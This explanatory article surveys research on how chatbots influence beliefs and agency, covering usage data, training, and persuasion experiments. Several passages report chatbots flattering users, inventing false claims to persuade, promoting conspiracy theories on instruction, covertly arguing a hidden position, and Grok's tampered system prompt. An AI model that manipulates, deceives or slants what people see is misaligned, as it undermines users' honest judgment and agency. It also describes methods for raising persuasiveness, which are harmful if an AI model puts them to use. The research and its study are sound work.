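# How AI outputs shape human beliefs, concepts and agency

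## What beliefs, concepts and agency are, and how an AI system reaches them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models (LLMs), systems that companies train on very large amounts of text to produce text. People ask chatbots for facts, drafts and advice and use the answers, so the output can change what they believe, which ideas they think with, and how far their decisions remain their own. Psychologists, political scientists, philosophers and AI companies study these effects, mostly through experiments and records of real conversations.

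### How many people use chatbots, and for what

Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. OpenAI's own 2025 research counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Someone with two accounts, or someone who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in, could therefore be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people who use ChatGPT.

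*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem, at least for one country, by asking people directly. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Searching for information is the most common use, at 42% of all adults, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Fewer adults use them for more personal purposes: 20% for medical advice, 13% for news, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so AI text also reaches people who never open a chatbot.

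OpenAI's *Signals individual data* sorts messages from individual accounts into three kinds: "asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means voicing a view or feeling without requesting anything. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is the most common kind outside work, while at work people are more than twice as likely to want something done. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have doubled the number of distinct tasks they have tried.

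Questions about one's own life make up a modest share of the traffic. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic ran an automated classifier over roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do, rather than for facts or general opinions. Of these, 26% concerned careers, or about one in 65 of all the conversations. A separate Anthropic analysis, which sorted conversations by what they produced, put guidance at 11%, behind explanations (17%) and documents (15%). The two classifiers evidently define guidance differently, and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public. Still, with audiences of this size, one conversation in 65 means a great many people are asking a chatbot about their jobs.

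### Belief, attitude, concept and agency

Suppose one of them is Dana, an invented accountant, who asks a chatbot late one evening whether she should leave her firm.

Part of her question is about facts. Dana thinks the firm will cut staff next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. This doesn't require active reflection. Dana also believes that she has a head, though she has probably not thought about it all week. Beliefs also vary in strength. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* uses "degree of belief", "degree of confidence" and "credence" for the same thing. The usual scale runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the conversation moves Dana from 0.6 to 0.8 on the staff cuts, it has changed her belief, though a yes-or-no question would miss the change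 if she answered "yes, probably" both before and after.

Philosophers count belief as an attitude, but survey researchers mostly use "attitude" more narrowly, for how favourably someone views a thing. Dana's dislike of her manager and a voter's support for a tax are attitudes in this sense. The narrow sense is useful here because it separates attitudes from beliefs, which differ in how they can be checked. We can check next year whether Dana was right about the staff cuts, but no event will show in the same way whether she was right to dislike her manager. A study that finds a chatbot shifting attitudes therefore cannot simply score the shift as towards or away from the truth.

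Shea's *Concepts* (2024) describes concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. The thought that birds fly, for example, uses the concepts of birds and flying, each of which can appear in other thoughts. Suppose the chatbot introduces Dana to "sunk cost", meaning time or money that has been used up and can't be recovered. Without learning anything new about her firm, she may stop treating her ten years there as a reason to stay, and she may apply the same idea next month to a half-finished renovation. A new concept changes how she sorts many questions, whereas a new belief more or less settles one, so the concept's effects are wider and harder to trace to one conversation.

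Agency is a person's capacity to form their own beliefs and aims and to act on them. Asking for advice does not reduce it, and neither does following good advice. It is harder to say when a conversation has reduced someone's agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition for chat transcripts. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentic to their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values. Dana would fit the first condition if the chatbot wrongly convinced her that accountants everywhere were easily finding better jobs. She would fit the second if it pressed her to rank salary above time with her children when, left to herself, she ranks them the other way. She would fit the third if she sent a bitter resignation letter that the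 chatbot wrote and that she did not mean.

In that last case Dana could still have written her own letter. Sharma and colleagues say that their definition concerns outcomes and not capacities, so a person can be situationally disempowered without having lost agency. Someone who acts very effectively can also be disempowered, if they are acting on values that someone else has pressed on them. The condition about value judgments is by far the hardest to observe, because it requires some knowledge of what Dana valued apart from the conversation. Largely for this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the *potential* for disempowerment in a transcript and not whether it happened.

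Persuasion is changing someone's belief or attitude by communication, whether the reasons are good or bad. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it. The chatbot persuades Dana if it points out that her pension rights improve in March and she decides to wait. Playing on her tiredness and her fear of looking timid until she resigns at midnight would be manipulation. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and plenty of real advice falls close to it.

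### How a chatbot comes to give the answer it gives

An LLM produces text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given everything in the conversation so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "Before you resign, you should", the word "check" might get a high probability and "sing" almost none. These probabilities come from the first stage of training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After this stage, the model is good at continuing text but not yet at giving advice. It might follow Dana's question with three more questions from other unhappy accountants, as on a web forum.

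Post-training turns this into a chatbot that answers people. In the approach that Sharma and colleagues outline, people state which responses they prefer, and the developer trains a preference model to predict those choices. The developer then trains the chatbot further, using the preference model's scores as the reward. Suppose one reply advises Dana to save six months' pay first and another applauds her courage. If raters tend to pick the second, the chatbot will drift towards applause. Human ratings can thus encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues add that most such data records short-term preferences. Dana, for example, can rate the reply tonight but can't yet know how she will judge it next year.

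Developers no longer rely only on human ratings. They also write down how they want a model to behave and generate training examples from that document. In one case, described in Anthropic's guidance study, staff built artificial conversations about relationships in which the user pushes back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. The company was trying to reduce faults such as agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

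When Dana types her question, the software places a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions that she normally does not see. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find. All of this becomes part of the text that the model continues.

The developer can steer at every stage, by choosing the training text, by deciding what raters or grading models should reward, and by writing a system prompt for its own app. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on someone else's model, usually has only the system prompt and whatever documents it feeds in. For its own customers that may be plenty. A recruitment agency could instruct its "career assistant" to bring up vacancies whenever a user complains about work, and Dana would see friendly advice. (Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, can retrain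 it as well.)

Dana also steers the conversation, often without noticing. Her wording frames the discussion, and earlier messages influence later replies. Anthropic found that a model started off with a transcript full of flattery was less able to change course. If Dana has spent twenty messages describing her manager as a tyrant, the next reply starts from that description. Any thumbs-up she gives may also feed into later training.

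### Five channels of influence

An answer built this way can reach Dana through five channels.

- Argument: the chatbot openly gives her reasons and evidence for leaving or for staying.
- Hidden slant: a leaning that she has not asked for and may not notice shapes which facts she sees, or which words a writing tool suggests as she drafts her letter.
- Agreement: the chatbot endorses what she already thinks, and she comes away surer of it.
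- Ready answers: she takes the verdict as it stands and skips the reasoning she would otherwise have done.
- New ideas or wording: she picks up a concept, a strategy or a turn of phrase from the AI and goes on using it, perhaps passing it to others.

The last of these affects far more than the individual. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Machine culture* that chatbots have become a new way to pass on culture, and that some AI systems also add things to it that no person had thought of. A real conversation may combine all five channels, and the transcript alone will rarely show which of them influenced Dana.

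### How researchers measure influence

If Dana asks a chatbot about leaving her job and resigns a week later, the chatbot may have had nothing to do with it, because she was already unhappy when she asked. Researchers can isolate the chatbot's effect through random assignment. For example, they recruit 1,000 employees who are unsure about their jobs and randomly assign some to discuss the decision with a chatbot and the rest to a control group that discusses something unrelated, such as cooking. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including unhappiness, so any later difference larger than luck would produce is the effect of the conversation.

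Here is an invented result. Afterwards everyone rates the statement "I should leave my job this year" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Out of every 100 people in the control group, 13 answer 1, 20 answer 2, 34 answer 3, 20 answer 4 and 13 answer 5. Their average is 3.0. The chatbot group averages 3.3. Whether 0.3 points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with, and the standard deviation (SD) measures that. To get it, take each answer's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Twenty-six people sit two points away and forty sit one point away, so:

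SD = √((26 × 4 + 40 × 1) / 100) = √1.44 = 1.2

The effect is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare this study with one that used a seven-point scale. But the result depends on how much the control group's answers vary. If their SD had been 0.6, the same 0.3 points would have been an effect of 0.5 SD.

Other studies report effects in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. In the control group, 33% agree, meaning they answer 4 or 5. The chatbot group's average would reach 3.3 if 30 in every 100 people moved up one step. Agreement would rise by 30 pp, to 63%, if all 30 moved from 3 to 4, but it would not rise if they all started at 1 or 2. The same effect in SDs can therefore correspond to different changes in percentage points. Some persuasion studies ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and call a move from 40 to 44 "4 percentage points",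 but this is a distance along the scale, not a share of people.

The precision of the estimate also depends on sample size. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, the usual allowance for chance, runs from about 0.15 to 0.45 points. With 100 in each, it runs from slightly below zero to about 0.63, so the result would be consistent with the chatbot having no effect.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Straight after a conversation, participants still remember the arguments clearly, and some will give the answer they think the researchers want. In better studies, researchers ask again weeks later. If the gap between the groups has shrunk from 0.3 points to 0.1, a third of the effect has lasted, provided that similar people dropped out of each group in the meantime.

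Outside the laboratory, researchers can often offer a treatment but not make people take it. Suppose 60% of the people offered a chatbot open it and move by 0.3 points, while the rest do not move. The average for the whole group then moves by 0.18 points. This is the effect of being *assigned* to the chatbot, called the intention-to-treat effect, and it is what matters to an employer deciding whether to offer one. Dividing 0.18 by 0.6 gives 0.3, the effect of *receiving* the treatment among people who take it up when offered. This calculation is valid only if the offer alone changes nobody's mind and the control group doesn't use chatbots. The second condition is getting hard to guarantee because half of US adults already use them. Comparing people who opened the chatbot with those who ignored it would be even less reliable, since people who are keener to quit may also be more likely to open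 it.

Experiments of this kind usually pay people to discuss a topic that the researchers chose, whereas Dana chose her own topic and her mortgage depends on the answer. Records of ordinary conversations include people in her position but have no control group. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts in its guidance study cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

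## How chatbots persuade people by argument

In most experiments on argument, participants rate a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with a model. Researchers use the system prompt to set which side the model argues. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of such experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Across all the conditions tested, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

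Much of this effect comes from reading alone. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9. The figures for GPT-4.5 were 6.9 and 3.6. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. A nine-point shift would therefore have shrunk to between three and four points, which is still a large change for a nine-minute conversation.

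### Which features make a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models argue more effectively, up to a point. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in the first stage of training. They gave a range of open-weight models the same simple post-training for conversation so that the models would be comparable. Among these models, ten times more computation increased persuasion by 1.8 points.

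Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two versions are probably the same size, so OpenAI's changes to post-training presumably explain the difference. On the researchers' trend line, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

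The researchers also did their own post-training for persuasion. Training a model to imitate 9,000 especially successful conversations made it barely more persuasive. Adding a reward model helped more. This second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. On Meta's open-weight Llama models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline opinion shift of 7.3 points.

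According to the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, one small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o, when a reward model chose each reply from twelve drafts. Models this small can run on a laptop, where no company's safeguards apply. The same method added only 0.6 points to the big companies' models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

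Microtargeting, or fitting the message to the individual, turned out to add little to persuasion, though it has worried people since the claims about the firm Cambridge Analytica and the votes of 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in other versions added details such as age, gender and party. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in any version. Smaller studies had found no clear gain. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, fed personal data to GPT-4 and could not distinguish the effect of its tailored messages from that of generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result on controversial US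 issues.

These findings are compatible, because a small effect needs an enormous sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual threshold, researchers need roughly 16 × (SD / difference)² people in each. Assume an SD of 20 points:

16 × (20 / 0.43)² ≈ 35,000 people per group

Very few studies of persuasion are that large. Argyle and colleagues also found that interactive conversation was not clearly better than a generic message. Sample size is a weaker explanation for this result, because detecting a three-point difference takes only about 700 people per group on the same assumption. It is unclear why the results disagree, but the gain from conversation is probably real, because it appeared with two different models in the much larger British experiments.

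The wording of the system prompt mattered more than personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging. Both methods come from work on persuasion between humans, and people may find a machine's sympathy less convincing.

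### Voters and campaign advertisements

Views on presidential candidates should be harder to change than views on policies that people rarely think about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before three elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In late summer 2024, about 2,300 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Harris) to 100 (for Trump), then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada (1,530 people) and 9.9 in Poland (2,118 people) before their 2025 elections. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so it is not comparable with an effect measured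 against a control group.

Most of the movement came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Published accounts differ on which Americans moved further. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an article from Cornell University, reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points after discussing policy with the pro-Harris chatbot, while likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points after doing so with the pro-Trump one. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the opposite pattern, with Harris voters moving almost four points and Trump voters about 2.3. The regression tables from Lin and colleagues fit Waldron's figures better, since the gap between the two chatbots was somewhat wider among people who started closer to Trump.

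Supporters had little room to move further up the preference scale, but after talking with the chatbot on their own side, they said they were more likely to vote. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher than before, and Harris supporters 2.4 points higher. About a third of the effect on candidate preference in the US remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

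A separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced much larger shifts. Strong opponents who faced arguments for the measure ended 14.8 points more favourable to it than a control group, while strong supporters who faced arguments against it ended 5.6 points less favourable. The first comparison included only 99 people, so the 14.8-point figure is imprecise. Still, it makes sense that people are easier to persuade about psychedelics than about Trump.

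In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and seven models. In August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video that made the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated. Support rose by 20.3 percentage points after the chatbot and 13.5 after the video.

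On a second issue, the minimum wage, the video advertisement failed to load, so the researchers used an estimate of its effect from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the samples. In this rougher comparison, the chatbots persuaded 13.6% of people and the advertisement persuaded 5.9%.

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues had newer models argue against each participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The pooled estimates have wide margins of error, but the order was the same on both issues. The chatbots were also more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. This may reflect the participants more than the models, because only people who started out conservative on the issue heard liberal arguments.

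An earlier study by the same group had found chatbots no more persuasive than advertisements, so newer models seem to have improved. But the comparison favored the chatbots, because the median chatbot in the first experiment wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. Advertisements also reach people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot, and it is uncertain how many people would do so without being paid.

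### How much the facts contribute

Because the facts-and-evidence prompt had worked well, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Conversations were more persuasive in conditions with more claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

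However, no one assigned the number of claims at random, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone, length and structure of the replies. Lin and colleagues instead forbade some chatbots to use facts and evidence. With this restriction, the gap between the two sides' chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Removing personal information in Poland made no detectable difference.

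Chen and colleagues object that a model under such a ban may argue badly in general. Their own results also count against the idea that more facts always help. They used the same facts-and-evidence prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues, and it did not increase persuasion on average across all models. It appeared to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. When they had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest association. The causation may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already agreeing.

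Both sets of results would fit if adding facts makes a chatbot more persuasive only up to some level, and the newest GPT models reach that level unprompted. Telling them to add more facts may then leave less room for whatever else was persuading people. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it by varying the number of claims within one model.

More claims also meant more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. The share was lower in most of the conditions that persuaded best:

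| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt | +2.3 against the bare instruction | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025); −10 and −14 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments |
| Reward model on Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of successful conversations on Llama models | +0.3, within the range of chance | +4.9 |

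The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personal data. Such a chatbot would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

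In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more, or more reliable, information about one side than the other. According to Waldron, the pattern matches research on social media, which finds that users on the right share more inaccurate information. Neither observation explains what in the models produces the difference.

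### Whether the truth has an advantage

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This may be because the truth is easier to argue for, or because the chatbot would have been persuasive on either side and the researchers had told it to argue for the true one.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. A later check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The researchers let the chatbot lie in three of the four experiments. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which behaved differently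 from the other models.

| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing against | Change when arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | −11.0 | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 89% |
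| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82% |

When either version of GPT-4o was free to lie, arguing for and against the conspiracy had statistically indistinguishable effects on belief. Some newer models were more persuasive when arguing for it and others when arguing against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as less adversarial, with stronger arguments and newer information. They had picked theories they half believed, so this chatbot had the easier job of agreeing with them.

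The averages don't show that, in the first experiment, large shifts were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. Arguing against it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. Many people came to think the theory might have some truth to it, while a smaller number abandoned it almost completely.

A larger difference appeared in what participants were willing to post on social media. They wrote a mock post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much weaker effects. Even with Claude and Grok, which had raised belief by more than 20 points, willingness to publish a supporting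 post rose by only about 9 percentage points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. People may be more careful about what they post publicly than about what they privately believe. These results measure only stated intentions, because participants did not actually post anything.

The false beliefs could also be corrected. Immediately after the experiment, people had a second conversation in which they were told that the AI had misled them and its false claims were rebutted one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to 6 points below its level before the first conversation. Outside a laboratory, people don't usually get such a prompt correction.

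Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. Often it started setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14 points. In the rest, it did promote the theory, but with only 64% of its usual effect.

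That remaining effect came mostly from true statements. A chatbot can make a false theory look plausible by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker who checks each claim may find nothing false. Instructing a chatbot to be accurate therefore prevents made-up claims far better than it prevents the misleading use of true ones. The instruction is also only a line in a system prompt, so anyone who wants to promote a conspiracy theory can leave it out.

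Developers can build models that resist instructions to promote a conspiracy theory, as in the case of GPT-5.2. When researchers told it to argue for the conspiracy and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued for the conspiracy in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Fewer than 4% of its claims were false. The other three companies' models were of the same generation but complied in 88% to 97% of cases, so this resistance does not develop automatically as models improve.

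### Why a bias warning weakens a chatbot

The chatbot in these experiments had no known politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether perceived political bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

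Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger warning added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without any warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and the shorter warning had nearly the same effect. The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether dropped from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, which didn't specify a direction, had no effect.

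In the transcripts, people who read the stronger version of the warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as partisans defending their side. A more charitable interpretation is that these people were responding sensibly to a biased source. If a source picks its facts to suit one party, each fact is weaker evidence, because the source would have left out the inconvenient ones. A sensible listener should discount those facts and press for the other side of the story. Listeners who read the general caution couldn't tell from it which way to adjust, which would explain why it had no effect.

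The chatbot in this case was arguing for the expert consensus, so the warning made people harder to correct. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore protect supporters from accurate information as well as propaganda. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings about motive instead of party. The warnings explained that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, and a more specific version revealed which answer the AI had been instructed to promote. According to the title, this approach gives some protection, but it cannot be complete, because the voters Lin and colleagues studied still changed their views even though they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

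In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more in general were easier to persuade in either direction. Costello and colleagues also found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Party, age and religion did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

### Evidence or the look of evidence

A chatbot's facts might persuade people for either of two reasons. People may weigh the claims, notice the weak ones and change their views as far as the good ones justify. Or a confident list of specific claims may persuade them because it looks like evidence, whether or not the claims are true.

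Several of the results above are compatible with either account. A chatbot without facts would lose force on both, and so would a chatbot with a known partisan slant. Special trust in machines is an unlikely alternative. Waldron describes a further study in which a chatbot's arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought that they were talking to a human expert. (Trust in experts could still have played a part.)

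The two accounts do differ on false claims. If people were good at weighing evidence, a chatbot that lies for a false theory should be clearly less persuasive than one that argues against it, but with GPT-4o it was not. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that the number of inaccurate claims made no difference to persuasion when the total number of claims was the same, which suggests that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

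They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Results from the newer models hint at the same conclusion, since Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracies by more than Gemini 3 Pro did, with less than half the proportion of false claims. Apparently, lying isn't what makes a chatbot persuasive, even if listeners mostly fail to notice it.

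Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used reasoning questions that have a right answer rather than political ones. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five such questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. For the final question, the researchers had chosen one on which each student felt unsure. Students adopted the AI's answer to it 82% of the time when that answer was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference well within chance. Over four experiments, the right answer had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

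People who know a subject can test a claim against other things they know, but people who don't can judge little more than whether it sounds right. Nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes. For most people on most topics, then, persuasion depends mostly on whether the claims look like evidence. Changing their minds in response is not foolish, since specific claims from a source with no obvious motive are usually true. The main evidence against this explanation is that arguments against conspiracies produced more of the very large changes of mind and had far more effect on what people would publish. The ratings by Chen and colleagues also count against the crudest version of the explanation, because displaying sources and numbers was not by itself associated with greater persuasion.

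If listeners cannot tell true claims from false ones, any advantage for the truth has to come from the chatbot. This fits the results of the accuracy instruction, which weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracies by restricting what the model could say, without making the audience more discerning. A cleaner test would give people the same number of equally plausible claims and randomly vary only how many are true.

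## Slanted chatbots and writing suggestions in everyday use

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. The claim that white people there are victims of a genocide is false. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a shortstop's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic.

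xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning without authorisation. This person had got around the company's review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Another change to Grok's instructions preceded the July episode in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

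One edited instruction changed Grok's replies across X within hours, without retraining. Users noticed at once because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. A more careful operator would have the chatbot wait until the subject came up naturally.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this more careful approach. They built a chatbot platform, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks they paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning trips, so that it would become familiar. Participants could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they normally used.

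In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to wait for a conversation about something like jobs, taxes or automation, then work in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation.
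- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

All participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday topics.

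| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero; its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. Weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

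Many participants never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

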